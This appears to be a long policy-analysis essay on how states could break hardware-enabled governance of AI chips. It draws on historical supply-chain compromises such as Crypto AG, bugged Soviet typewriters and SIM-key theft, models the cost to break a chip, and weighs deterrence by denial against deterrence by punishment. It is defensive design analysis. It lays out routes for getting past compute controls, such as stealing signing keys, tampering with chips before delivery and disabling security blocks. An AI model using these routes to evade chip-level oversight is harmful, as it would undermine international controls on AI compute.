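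| SIM-card keys | Keys were safe between the factory and the phone company | Unknown | About 5 years | Leaked documents |
| RSA SecurID | The supplier could protect its customers' secrets | Unknown for the thieves, about $66 million for RSA | Probably days | RSA's own analysts |

### A supplier with secret owners

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a Washington Post investigation that draws on leaked CIA and German histories, describes how the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought the company in 1970. They paid about $5.75 million, roughly $50 million today. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had designed the inner workings of one of Crypto AG's machines in 1967. Crypto AG sold secure models to friendly governments and weakened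 ones to everyone else, and the NSA could sometimes read messages from the weakened models in seconds instead of months. The buyers included South American dictatorships that took part in Operation Condor, a joint campaign against their opponents, according to National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices* (2020).

The CIA and its German partner split the company's profits, so for years the customers paid for the attack on themselves. At times in the 1980s, the company's machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The CIA bought out its partner for $17 million in 1993, later had to subsidise the company, and sold its assets in 2018.

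The operation remained secret despite several scares. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992, and the Baltimore Sun exposed part of the NSA's role in 1995. At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran started buying again almost immediately.

Some of the company's engineers came closer to the truth than its customers. Peter Frutiger apparently fixed Syria's machines without permission, and the chief executive fired him after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. Another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared being unable to break it. The factory had built 50 machines with it before managers intervened, and they sold those machines to banks. Most employees never learned who owned the company, so their honesty did not protect its customers.

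### Equipment altered on the way

In 1983 an American ally found a Soviet bug in equipment at one of its embassies and warned the United States. *Learning from the Enemy*, an official NSA history (Maneki, 2012), describes what followed. The NSA quietly replaced most of the electronic equipment in the US embassy in Moscow and took 11 tons of material home to examine. On 23 July 1984 a technician found a bug in an electric typewriter. Searchers eventually found 16 bugged typewriters in Moscow and Leningrad, the oldest shipped in 1976.

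The bugs recorded text as secretaries typed it, before it was encrypted, so the strength of the embassy's cipher machines made no difference. Soviet intelligence officers probably installed them while customs officials held the typewriters. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could do this in half an hour, so the cost per machine was probably very low. The fixed cost of developing the bugs is unknown but was probably high, because they contained circuits more advanced than the engineers had seen before.

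American inspectors examined typewriters at the embassy in 1978 and found nothing. The bugs in use at the time ran on batteries, but the technician had assumed that any bug would be connected to the power supply and so X-rayed only the parts connected to it.

The NSA has also intercepted deliveries. Glenn Greenwald's *No Place to Hide* (2014) reproduced a 2010 document, leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, in which an NSA manager described how the agency diverted servers and routers on their way to foreign targets, altered them and sent them on. The manufacturer did not have to cooperate or even know. Cisco, whose packaging appeared in a published photograph, complained to President Obama. It later began sending some sensitive orders to unrelated addresses to hide the customer's identity from interceptors.

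### Keys kept somewhere else

Every SIM card contains a secret key, and the phone company needs a copy to recognise the card. The Intercept, also citing Snowden's documents, reported that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, collected these keys in 2010 as card makers sent them to phone companies. In one two-week trial, it obtained 85,000 keys from six email addresses. If extracting the key from one card took a week, one laboratory team would have needed about 1,600 years to collect that many.

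Gemalto, the largest SIM maker, disputes the scale of the theft. After an internal investigation, Gemalto (2015) accepted that an operation "probably happened" and linked it to two intrusions it had noticed in 2010 but could not attribute. It said that the intruders had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. It also said that it had never supplied the Somali phone company that reportedly lost 300,000 keys. GCHQ's documents partly support Gemalto, since the automated method obtained nothing from Pakistani networks, which the company says used its secure transfer system. In both accounts, the agencies went after keys in transit. Gemalto says they did so because attacking a large number of SIM cards remotely, one by one, is extremely difficult.

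The security company RSA had a similar weakness. Its SecurID tokens display a six-digit code that an employee types in to log on, and each token's codes depend on a secret number called a seed. WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told* reports that RSA kept copies of the seeds on one well-protected server, the "seed warehouse". When hackers broke into RSA in 2011, tens of millions of people were using the tokens, many of them in government agencies, banks and defence companies.

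RSA traced the attack as it happened, according to Pixel Envy's *Inside the 2011 RSA Breach*, but the consequences are still disputed. The NSA and the defence contractor Lockheed Martin said that Chinese intelligence agencies had used the stolen seeds to get into American defence companies. Former RSA executives say there is too little evidence for this. RSA's security chief said in 2011 that attacks on its customers had all failed because the company had warned them in time (SiliconANGLE, 2011).

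Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack* reports that Lockheed Martin replaced 45,000 tokens. This was practical because tokens are cheap and small enough to mail. If a thief copied secret keys permanently fused into governed chips at the factory, replacing 45,000 chips at $40,000 each would cost $1.8 billion.

The public knows about these cases because someone talked, leaked documents or found a bug, so they are not a random sample of what intelligence services do. A state that had broken a chip in a laboratory might leave no such evidence. An indirect route may also be unavailable. The CIA's history describes Soviet and Chinese codes in the early 1950s as all but impenetrable, and neither country ever bought from Crypto AG. The cases therefore show that states avoid the strongest barrier when they can, but not how often they do so.

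### The cheapest route

The cost to break a system is the cost of its cheapest route. If route i has a fixed cost Fᵢ and a per-chip cost mᵢ, the cost of unlocking n chips is the smallest value of

Fᵢ + n·mᵢ.

The table gives invented costs for three ways of unlocking the example fleet of 100,000 governed chips.

| Route | Fixed cost | Per-chip cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening chips in a laboratory | $50 million | $10,000 | $1.05 billion |
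| Altering chips before delivery | $100 million | $500 | $150 million |
| Obtaining the key that signs licences | $30 million | $10 | $31 million |

A better enclosure might double the per-chip cost of the laboratory attack and raise its total to $2.05 billion, but the attacker could still break the fleet for $31 million by stealing the signing key. If the key's owner then made the key impossible to steal, the attacker would turn to the delivery route, and the cost would rise only to $150 million.

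The cheapest route also depends on how many chips the attacker wants. If a state could not get the signing key and needed only 100 chips, opening them in a laboratory would cost about $51 million, compared with $100 million for altering them before delivery. The enclosure would then be the part worth strengthening.

The risk of exposure can matter as well as money. The Intercept notes that GCHQ could have bribed a SIM maker's employee or broken into a factory, but with a substantial risk of being caught. A covert adversary might pay more for a method that is less likely to be detected. An overt adversary does not mind exposure, but foreign suppliers may stop dealing with it once it breaks the rules, which would rule out some of the cheap methods. It would therefore do better to steal the keys while it still appears to be complying.

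Nobody can list in advance every way to attack secure hardware. The NSA's searchers expected to find the Soviet bug in encryption equipment, but it was elsewhere. An estimate of the cost to break a device is therefore an upper limit, and it falls whenever someone finds a cheaper method.

### Where a governed chip is exposed

Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, and a semiconductor company can have more than 16,000 suppliers, according to *The Die is Cast* (Levine, 2020). Designers buy ready-made blocks of circuitry from other companies and use outside software to lay out the chip. A hidden weakness in either could end up in every copy of the chip. During fabrication, someone with access to the factory could alter the circuit or the materials. An attacker could also add or swap parts during packaging, when workers mount the silicon in its protective housing. Tampering at this stage would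 matter particularly for flexHEG, whose security depends on the enclosure around the chip.

Counterfeits can also enter the supply chain between the factory and the customer. In 2011 the US Government Accountability Office set up a fictitious company and asked for quotes on military-grade parts, using part numbers it had made up. Vendors in China sent at least 40 offers, and several delivered parts that could not have been genuine.

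After delivery, the chip's security still depends on the people who sign its licences and firmware. A state that stole the licence-signing key could approve its own chips indefinitely without opening any of them. If it stole the firmware-signing key, it could replace the software that enforces the rules. The number of chips exposed by one stolen key depends on how many accept that key.

Tests cannot rule out a hidden change to a chip. According to Levine, the most thorough method is to take the chip apart and compare its layout with a trusted design, which partly or completely destroys the chip. Electrical tests may miss extra circuits that stay inactive until a particular signal arrives. Small differences in power use or timing could reveal such circuits, but ordinary variation between chips can hide those differences. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues,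 2026) reviewed the available countermeasures and found none sufficient by itself. It recommends several layers of protection, with the strongest reserved for the chips and production steps where an attack would do the most damage.

### Protecting the keys

The SIM and SecurID systems needed a second copy of each secret because the same number had to produce a code and check it. A governed chip can avoid this by generating a private key that never leaves the chip and registering only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. There is then no central store of private keys to steal, although a dishonest factory could still interfere with how the chip generates its key.

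The keys that sign licences and firmware must exist outside the chips, but control over them can be split among people in different countries. Suppose an update needs signatures from any three of five holders, and a state has a 10% chance of compromising each holder. If those chances are independent, the state has about a 0.9% chance of obtaining enough signatures, compared with 10% if a single holder could sign alone. The internet's central address directory has a similar safeguard, as several people from different countries must take part before anyone can use its master key.

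The chances may not be independent, because one flaw could expose all five keys if the holders keep them in the same model of device. The holders may also sign an update without noticing that it contains a weakness, and then an attacker wouldn't need to steal any keys. Requiring more signatures also makes an update easier to block. If chips stopped working without a new update every three months, as in one proposed version of flexHEG, a dispute between governments could shut down the whole fleet. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers requiring approvers or a supermajority to agree to new rules, with a baseline set of rules as a fallback.

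### Designs that rivals can trust

An open design lets every government look for weaknesses before it relies on a chip. Publishing the details helps attackers little, since the most dangerous attackers are the participating states, which would know them anyway. *International Security Applications* names existing projects that could supply parts of such a design, including OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. It also argues that a patient, expert-reviewed process would probably produce more secure chips than commercial companies do, because those companies rush to release new products.

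Inspection may still miss a subtle weakness. When the US government adopted the encryption standard DES in 1977, outsiders suspected that the NSA had sabotaged parts of the design that had not been explained. Cryptographers took more than a decade to discover that those parts made DES stronger against one type of attack, although its short key did weaken it. Rival governments could ask designers to justify each choice as they make it, which would make sabotage harder to hide. But physical defences are harder to check than cryptography because engineers have no comparably mature theory for them.

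Governments that cannot agree on one design could each supply part of the chip. Everything might pass through two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, with one inside the other. *International Security Applications* suggests that this duplication might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of a chip's price. For the example fleet, the extra five percentage points would come to $200 million.

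A bloc trying to cheat would already know any weakness in its own processor, so in the worst case it would have to defeat only its rival's. If both processors are built to the same specification, a mistake in it could also affect both. Because the device locks when the processors disagree, either bloc could disable the other's chips by making its own processor give the wrong answer.

Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips. Each would then have a strong reason to make them hard to open. This is less suitable for the guarantee processor, because a bloc that built its rival's licence mechanism could hide a way to restrict the rival's chips.

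### Watching production

Publishing a chip's design does little good if the factory makes a different chip. *International Security Applications* proposes cameras and resident observers from each major bloc, and testing of every guarantee processor by an organisation other than the manufacturer. Inspectors would also choose about one finished device in 1,000 at random for much more extensive tests, including detailed imaging of some chips. If 1,000 chips were compromised, inspectors would have about a 63% chance of selecting at least one of them. For the example fleet, they would test about 100 chips, and destroying them all would cost $4 million.

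Allocating chips at random also adds protection and costs little. If nobody can predict which customer will receive which chip, a state that has sabotaged one batch cannot be sure of buying it. The NSA's replacement equipment for Moscow is a precedent for protecting deliveries. Staff X-rayed each item before it left, sealed it in bags that the Soviet Union could not copy and put microscopic marks on the staples in its wrapping. As far as the NSA knows, nobody tampered with any of it.

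Such precautions work only if the recipients use them properly. Maneki describes how an NSA chemist visited a US Navy ship in 1984 whose crew received secret keys in tamper-protected canisters. The man in charge had taken out all the keys at once, which defeated the protection.

With all these layers in place, an outsider would have to corrupt the factory, the random allocation and a testing laboratory, and would still risk detection if someone imaged a bad chip. *International Security Applications* concludes that even with imperfect oversight, some other attack would probably be easier. That seems reasonable for a foreign intelligence service trying to infiltrate someone else's factory.

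### When a suspect makes the chips

A state bound by the rules may also be home to the companies that design or manufacture the chips. It can then recruit their managers or use its legal powers over them, rather than smuggle an agent into the factory. The CIA had no such powers over Crypto AG's founder, but it secured a long partnership with him for modest sums, including $855,000 under a 1960 agreement and a retainer of $70,000 a year. A state could also follow Crypto AG's example of two product lines, exporting properly governed chips while keeping a secretly unlocked version for itself.

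Oversight therefore has to cover the chips a producer keeps at home at least as closely as those it exports. Foreign observers could watch the factory, but the host government would control their visas, their electricity and the police outside. In Moscow, the Soviet authorities switched off the embassy's lift after the first day of the NSA's delivery, and staff had to carry most of the equipment up and down the stairs. A host could obstruct observers in similarly small ways and claim that it was carrying out maintenance. Ilhan and colleagues suggest using neutral third parties to verify production, and sharing data in ways that protect manufacturers' secrets. However, neutrality is hard to guarantee. Switzerland's reputation for it helped to sell Crypto AG's rigged machines.

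*Fall Crypto AG* (GPDel, 2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign intelligence services owned Crypto AG and were exporting weak machines. Swiss intelligence then gathered technical information so that it could read the messages itself. If the United States hid a way to disable governed chips, the state that owned them might likewise find the weakness and use it to take control of the mechanism.

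The committee believes that Switzerland's own government never received weak machines, partly because officials could check them and influence their design. It concluded that buying encryption from foreign suppliers would be irresponsible. Few countries could avoid foreign suppliers for AI chips, because so few companies can make them.

China is already suspicious of American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A government that fears a hidden off-switch has a legitimate reason to take governed chips apart, even if it intends to keep to an agreement. But what its engineers learn would also help them unlock the chips, so a state could do much of the one-time research for an attack just by checking the chips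 it had bought.

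## Whether any finite cost to break can be enough

That research belongs to the fixed cost, which an attacker pays once. A finite cost can deter a state, but only if most of it falls on each chip separately, because a large fleet spreads even a huge one-time cost thinly. Unlocking n chips costs more than it is worth when F + n·m > V, so the per-chip cost has to satisfy

m > (V − F)/n.

Let F be $1 billion, as much as RAND's highest category of attacker spends on a whole operation. The required per-chip cost for the example fleet of 100,000 governed chips then depends on what the fleet is worth to the attacker.

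| Value of the fleet to the attacker | Per-chip cost needed to deter |
|---|---|
| $4 billion (market value) | $30,000 |
| $10 billion | $90,000 |
| $50 billion | $490,000 |
| $500 billion | $4.99 million |

The required cost is finite in every row, but it is difficult to build chips that cost this much to unlock and to keep the cost of unlocking them that high for as long as anyone wants them. Raising the fixed cost, F, helps little. If V is $10 billion, raising F from $1 billion to $2 billion lowers the required per-chip cost only from $90,000 to $80,000.

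### Flaws that open every chip

A flaw in the licence software, or a stolen signing key, may expose every chip at once. If the initial break costs $1 billion and each chip then takes $10 of work, unlocking a fleet of 100,000 chips costs $1.001 billion, and unlocking a million costs only $1.01 billion. To deter a government that put V at $10 billion, the search for the flaw would have to cost about $10 billion, or some 33,000 person-years at $300,000 each. No designer can promise that, because finding a flaw is partly luck and a small team might do it in its first month.

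Some physical defences have the same weakness. Petrie and Aarne discuss an enclosure whose unique electrical properties generate a secret key. Opening the enclosure would destroy the key, and without it the chip could not decrypt the firmware it needs to run. But an attacker who obtained the unencrypted firmware once could use it on every chip, and so would not need to defeat 100,000 enclosures. One dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak that firmware.

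Designers can limit the damage by making groups of chips differ. Petrie suggests using a different licensing key for each batch. With ten equal batches, one stolen key would open 10,000 of the example chips. The thief would need the other nine keys to open the rest, although a single break-in might yield all ten if one organisation kept them.

### Whether physical attacks scale

Ansari thinks attacks that open chips in a laboratory do not scale, because each chip takes about as much work as the last. A great power could still afford them at $100,000 a chip, so the argument depends on how high the cost per chip is.

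Petrie and Aarne are less confident in the hardware. They judge that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and they find it hard to estimate m, the cost of breaking each further device. Ansari could still be right, since a state that can open one enclosure may be unable to open 100,000. But if nobody can estimate m, nobody can say whether the chips meet any row of the table.

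Public evidence does little to narrow the range. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, only four products on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, had the top physical rating under the FIPS 140 standard. Nobody had publicly broken them, but their makers disclose little about how they work, and a state that had broken one would have no reason to announce it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for stricter specifications meant to stop states. An enclosure for an AI chip also has to let out far more heat than one for a small security processor, up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists protection against physical attack by states as an open challenge.

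Even a careful measurement of the cost of unlocking one chip could overstate the cost per chip of unlocking many, because people get faster with practice. Theodore Wright reported in *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936) that the labour needed for each aircraft fell by about 20% whenever total output doubled. If the cost of unlocking a chip fell by only 10% with each doubling, and the first chip cost $100,000, the average over 100,000 chips would be about $20,000, and unlocking them all would cost about $2 billion instead of $10 billion. Nobody has published figures for repeated attacks on enclosures, so the rate of learning is unknown.

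The cost of breaking in per chip also depends on the size of the enclosure, which might surround a single chip or a whole rack. If opening an enclosure of any size cost $1 million, the cost per chip would be $1 million for a single-chip enclosure and about $14,000 for one around Nvidia's NVL72 rack, which holds 72 GPUs. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design and deploy, so the version of flexHEG that data centres could install soonest may be among the cheapest to break per chip. Large enclosures are also harder to keep closed. Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected stops. Unless the rack contains enough spares, someone has to open the enclosure to replace a failed part.

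A chip that destroys itself when someone opens it changes the calculation more than a thicker wall would. If only a fraction s of attempts succeed, and each unlocked chip contributes equally to V, an attack on the whole fleet does not pay when

F + n·m > s·V.

| Attempts that succeed | Per-chip cost needed if V is $10 billion | Per-chip cost needed if V is $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $90,000 | $490,000 |
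| 50% | $40,000 | $240,000 |
| 10% | $0 | $40,000 |

At a 10% success rate, a fleet worth $10 billion would yield only $1 billion of value, and the fixed cost alone would use that up. However, a state could practise on a few thousand chips and leave the rest alone until it had a reliable method. The defender also has to avoid destroying chips by mistake. If false alarms disabled one chip in 1,000 each year, the owner of the example fleet would lose a tolerable $4 million of hardware. At one chip in 20, the loss would be $200 million a year, which no honest owner would accept.

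### Thousands of off-switches on each chip

Petrie's off-switch is meant to make each chip more expensive to break by building thousands of security blocks into it. Each block generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, which signs a licence for that number. The block then checks the signature against a public key wired into the circuit. An old licence won't work because the number changes, and a block's usage allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. To use the chip without licences, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks and leave the logic around them intact. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual disadvantage of defenders, who must stop every attack while the attacker needs only one success.

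Jonathan_H, a LessWrong commenter who works at the enclosure maker TamperSec, roughly estimates that a single alteration to one chip would probably cost under $1,000 and take less than an hour on a machine that rents for $100 to $350 an hour. TamperSec benefits if customers think bare chips are easy to alter. Petrie notes that advanced chips have features too small for most common machines of this kind, so altering an AI chip could cost more.

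If the estimate is right, a single off-switch on each chip would add at most $100 million to the cost of unlocking the example fleet. If each chip instead had 10,000 blocks, and the attacker disabled 5,000 of them one at a time, at an hour each, machine time alone would cost $500,000 to $1.75 million per chip. That would be enough to deter a government that put V at $50 billion. Unlocking the whole fleet would take 500 million machine-hours.

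That result depends on each block taking an hour. If a state automated the work and spent a minute on each block, a chip would take 83 hours and cost between $8,300 and $29,000, which is less than the commercial rule requires when F is $1 billion.

The risk of damage may protect the chip better than the labour does. If each alteration has a 0.1% chance of ruining the chip, fewer than 1% of chips would survive 5,000 alterations. At 0.01%, about 61% would survive. Petrie therefore wants the security circuits placed beside the logic they control, where a slip would do the most harm. But an attacker might tolerate some damage. Nvidia sells H100s with 132 of their 144 processing units switched on, which lets it use silicon with manufacturing defects. A state might similarly accept a fleet that ran at 90% of its normal speed.

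All these figures assume that the attacker must defeat each block separately. But ten thousand copies of one design share its flaws, so a mistake in how it checks licences could open them all at once. The per-chip cost would then fall from hundreds of thousands of dollars to almost nothing. Petrie proposes putting several different designs on the same chip. Some would use different signature algorithms, some would work without a random number generator, and some would compare stored secrets without cryptography.

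If the blocks were split equally among four designs, an attacker who had to disable more than half of them would need flaws in three of the designs. With an independent 20% chance of finding a flaw in each design, the attacker would have about a 2.7% chance of success, compared with 20% against a single design. In practice, the same engineers using the same design software might repeat a mistake in all four. A stolen licensing key would also bypass every block that accepts it, which is why Petrie wants several parties to approve each licence.

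Ansari worries that the blocks are too small to resist measurement. This applies to the alternative blocks that store secrets, but less to Petrie's main design, in which a block checks signatures with a public key and contains no secret to measure. Weak protection against disturbance would matter for both, since an attacker who can make a check give the wrong result at the right moment does not need a secret.

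Larger blocks would solve part of the problem. If each block were ten times as large, 10,000 of them would take up about 5% of an H100's transistors, and 1,000 would take up 0.5%. Ansari's doubt is therefore a reason to expect fewer or more expensive blocks, but it doesn't rule out the design. Ansari also points out that the blocks are spread across the chip with no common barrier around them, while flexHEG's guarantee processor is easier to shield but is a single point of failure. A chip could have both distributed blocks and shielding, and Petrie lists an enclosure as a possible addition.

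Petrie's target is to stop a $1 billion secret project from unlocking 10,000 chips. If the project spent nothing on research, each chip would have to cost $100,000 to unlock. A design with that per-chip cost would also be strong enough for the example fleet when V is $10 billion, but it would fall far short at $50 billion. Nobody has built a chip with these blocks and tried to break it, so the $100,000 figure is still an untested goal.

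### Limits on speed

Laboratory work takes time as well as money. If each chip needs h hours on a workstation, and w workstations each run for H hours a year, unlocking n chips takes

T = n·h/(w·H) years.

If each chip takes ten hours and each workstation runs 7,000 hours a year, 20 workstations would need about seven years to get through the example fleet, and 200 would need under nine months. At $5 million per workstation, the additional 180 would cost $900 million. A state that put V at $10 billion would gladly pay that to finish more than six years sooner.

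The state is paying for chip-years, the number of unlocked chips multiplied by the time it can use them. If the chips remain useful at the frontier for three years, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, a fleet unlocked from the start would give the state 300,000 chip-years. If the chips started locked and the state had 20 workstations to unlock them, it would get about 63,000, because it would unlock only 42,000 chips in that time, many of them late. With 200 workstations, it would get about 264,000.

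Money does less to speed up the search for a method. Engineers have to examine a chip, try something, learn from the failure and try again, and ten teams cannot always do this ten times as fast as one. If the search took two of the three useful years, even 200 workstations would give the state only about 64,000 chip-years, roughly the same as 20 workstations with no search. Adding workstations also helps only if their makers can deliver them and the state can find people to run them. Running one for 7,000 hours a year takes four operators, so 200 would need 800 trained people.

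Delay also makes each unlocked chip less important. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grows about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, a fleet with 5% of the total when installed would have less than 1% two years later. A defender who can impose a long delay may not need to make the chips' security very expensive to break. But the delay has to apply to each generation of chips, including any that reuse a security design the state has already broken.

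### AI and the cost of finding flaws

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding flexHEG hardware to new accelerators and replacing the old ones at the frontier would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. An estimate of the cost to break made during chip design would have to hold for at least that long. AI is now finding flaws too quickly for anyone to rely on an estimate holding for that many years.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a way to halve the scheme's effective key size. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million.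 Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The supervising researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

Petrie wants some security blocks to use signatures of this kind, in case a state builds a quantum computer that can forge the ordinary ones. If a chipmaker had wired HAWK into its chips before July, no software update could have replaced it. Ansari mentions the same problem with existing secure processors, whose owners have to replace the hardware when a built-in algorithm fails. Replacing the hardware in the example fleet would cost $4 billion.

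AI models have broken other schemes besides HAWK. In the same month, researchers at ETH Zurich, Anthropic and other institutions released CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that each of five models broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes, and between six and 12 of the full-strength schemes in the harder group. Anthropic says models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier. Mythos Preview had also found programming mistakes in major cryptographic software libraries. These are closer to the flaws that might open a governed chip, because an attacker can exploit them even if the algorithm is sound.

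No product used the HAWK scheme, and the attack on it remains impractical against its larger keys. The attack also does not work on other schemes in the same family. Anthropic's second result, against the widely used cipher AES, applied only to a version with seven of the normal ten rounds and was still far too slow to use. Two researchers needed nearly a month to confirm that result, although the model had found it in a week.

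The HAWK result isn't evidence about physical attacks either. The model worked on a public mathematical description and could test its ideas on a computer. It did not have to open an enclosure, risk destroying a $40,000 chip or wait for lab equipment. AI might eventually speed up laboratory work too, by interpreting images of circuits or running workstations, but that claim would need separate evidence.

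The HAWK result therefore concerns the fixed cost F. If AI reduced F from $1 billion to $100 million, the total for the example fleet would fall only from $10 billion to $9.1 billion at a per-chip cost of $90,000. At a per-chip cost of $10, it would fall from $1.001 billion to $101 million. Cheaper discovery weakens security most where one flaw compromises every chip. AI could also make an expensive attack cheap by finding a software flaw in a chip that engineers had thought an attacker would have to physically open.

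Defenders can use the same models, and the HAWK flaw was found before anyone relied on the scheme. A chipmaker could spend far more than $100,000 looking for flaws before manufacture and correct firmware mistakes afterwards. But it cannot change the circuits once the chips are made, and attackers can try again with every new model, so the original search protects the chips less the longer they remain in use.

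### When a finite cost is enough

A finite cost to break is enough if a state can get the same compute another way for less, because a rational state would choose the cheaper option. It is also enough if unlocking the chips would take longer than they remain useful.

A lower cost to break may be enough against a covert adversary if the work is too large to hide. With 200 workstations, the state would have to move about 380 of the example chips out of the data centre and back every day for almost nine months. Petrie and Aarne think a secret state operation could involve hundreds of people, but they doubt that anyone could tamper with a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed. If the state could hide only 20 workstations, it could unlock 14,000 chips a year, however much money it had. This limit holds only if someone could notice a larger operation, which requires inspections or good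 intelligence.

The kind of spending matters more here than the amount. A $5 billion search for a software flaw could take place in ordinary offices far from the chips, and once it succeeded, the owner could install the result as if it were a routine update. A $1 billion effort to open chips by hand would be much harder to conceal. Designers who want attacks to be noticeable should therefore try to ensure that any attack requires physical work on each chip, even if they cannot make that work very expensive.

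An overt adversary has no reason to stop at 20 or even 200 workstations. With 2,000, it could process the example fleet in under four weeks, if it could get the machines and about 8,000 people to run them. At $5 million each, the machines would cost $10 billion, far less than the fleet would be worth to a government that put V at $50 billion.

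## Deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment

A government that can buy 2,000 workstations might still leave its chips alone if it expected other countries to punish it for an attack. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making success unlikely or too costly. A high cost to break is a form of denial, and it works even if nobody detects the attack.

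### Snyder's distinction

Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, introduced the two terms in a 1959 research paper and developed them in his 1961 book *Deterrence and Defense*. Torsvoll (2017), reviewing the reissued book under the same title, credits him as the first to draw the distinction. Snyder was thinking mainly of Western Europe, where the Soviet Union had much stronger ground forces than NATO. An army that could hold the border would deny the Soviet Union any territory. American nuclear bombers might not save the territory, but they could destroy Soviet cities in return.

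Snyder listed four things that an attacker weighs: how much it values its objective, how much it would lose from each possible response, how likely each response is, and how likely it is to gain the objective despite that response. Denial mainly affects the last of these, the attacker's "estimate of the probability of gaining his objective" (quoted in Gallagher 2019, *State of (Deterrence by) Denial*). Punishment mainly affects the attacker's expected losses and may leave its chance of success unchanged.

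Denial and punishment overlap, as Snyder acknowledged, because even an army that fails to stop an invasion inflicts losses on the invader. But they usually differ in how likely and how severe the response is. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, summarises Snyder as arguing that a defender will probably use its denial forces, which do limited damage, but may hesitate to carry out a devastating punishment. If both sides have nuclear weapons, the punisher could expect the same in return.

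The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat to defend one's own country is credible even if nobody states it, while a threat to fight over something abroad has to be made credible. A threat to impose sanctions for tampering in a rival's data centre is of the second kind. Sanctions would hurt the government's own exporters, so the rival might doubt that it would impose them. An enclosure that erases a chip's keys works without a government having to decide whether to carry out a threat.

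In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of the same book, Schelling also argues that a threat must leave the other side better off if it complies. McCallion (2025), in *Grand Strategy*, makes the same point about assurance, saying that a state must believe it will not suffer if it holds back. If a government thought its rivals might switch off its chips even if it complied, the threat of losing them would give it little reason not to tamper with the locks.

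### Both kinds in one calculation

Let q be the chance that an attack on governed chips succeeds, d the chance that other governments detect it and identify the attacker, r the chance that they then respond, and L what their response would cost the attacker. The attack does not pay when

F + n·m + d·r·L > q·V.

Denial raises the fixed cost F or the per-chip cost m, or lowers q. Punishment works through d·r·L.

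Attacking the example fleet of 100,000 chips costs $2 billion, made up of a $1 billion fixed cost and $10,000 per chip. If the fleet is worth $10 billion to a government and success is certain, the attack leaves that government $8 billion ahead. A designer could deter the attack by raising the per-chip cost above $90,000 or by cutting the chance of success below 20%. Other governments could deter it without changing the hardware by making the expected penalty exceed $8 billion. A $20 billion penalty would be enough if the attacker thought the chance of suffering it was above 40%.

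Yamashita gives an older formula, from the political scientist Alexander George. Deterrence is likely to succeed if the attacker believes that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B,

where p is the chance of retaliation, C + R is the attacker's cost and damage, and B is its gain. The formula counts the gain only when there is no retaliation. That is reasonable for an invasion if the response drives the invader out, but it is too optimistic for chips, because a punished government would still have the model it had trained. If C + R is $20 billion and B is $10 billion, George's formula requires a chance of retaliation above one third. If the attacker keeps its gain either way, the chance has to exceed one half.

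Denial can fail against a government that wants the compute badly enough. *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, a *per Concordiam* review of a book on denial, quotes the book's editors' warning that even a high likelihood of failure may not deter a highly motivated challenger, so strategists often add a threat of punishment. Suppose the attack on the example fleet costs $2 billion and has only a 10% chance of success, but the government values the fleet at $50 billion. The expected gain is $5 billion, or $3 billion after the cost of the attack, so an expected penalty of more than $3 billion would make the attack a net loss.

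Denial still has some value if deterrence fails. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), an article on denial strategies, repeats Snyder's point that the forces used for denial can also defend. An enclosure that takes ten hours to open still slows an attacker it failed to deter, while the threat of sanctions does not slow an attacker who has decided to accept them.

The article also argues that denial is easier to communicate, since an army can show its strength in exercises, while nobody can prove in advance that they are willing to punish. This advantage is smaller for chips. A manufacturer can invite researchers to attack its enclosure and publish the results, but a government that has privately found a flaw they missed will know the results are wrong.

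Denial also requires the defender to know where the attack will come, or, as Gallagher writes, to identify the battlefield before the battle begins. A chip designer may strengthen the enclosure, but that does not stop an attacker who steals a signing key. Punishment depends less on the attacker's route, provided that somebody notices the result.

### Chips that stop and chips that record

A tamper-responsive chip supports denial because it erases its keys or disables itself when someone breaks in. A tamper-evident chip only keeps traces of the break-in. This supports punishment by raising d, but the traces have no effect until an inspector finds them and a government acts on them.

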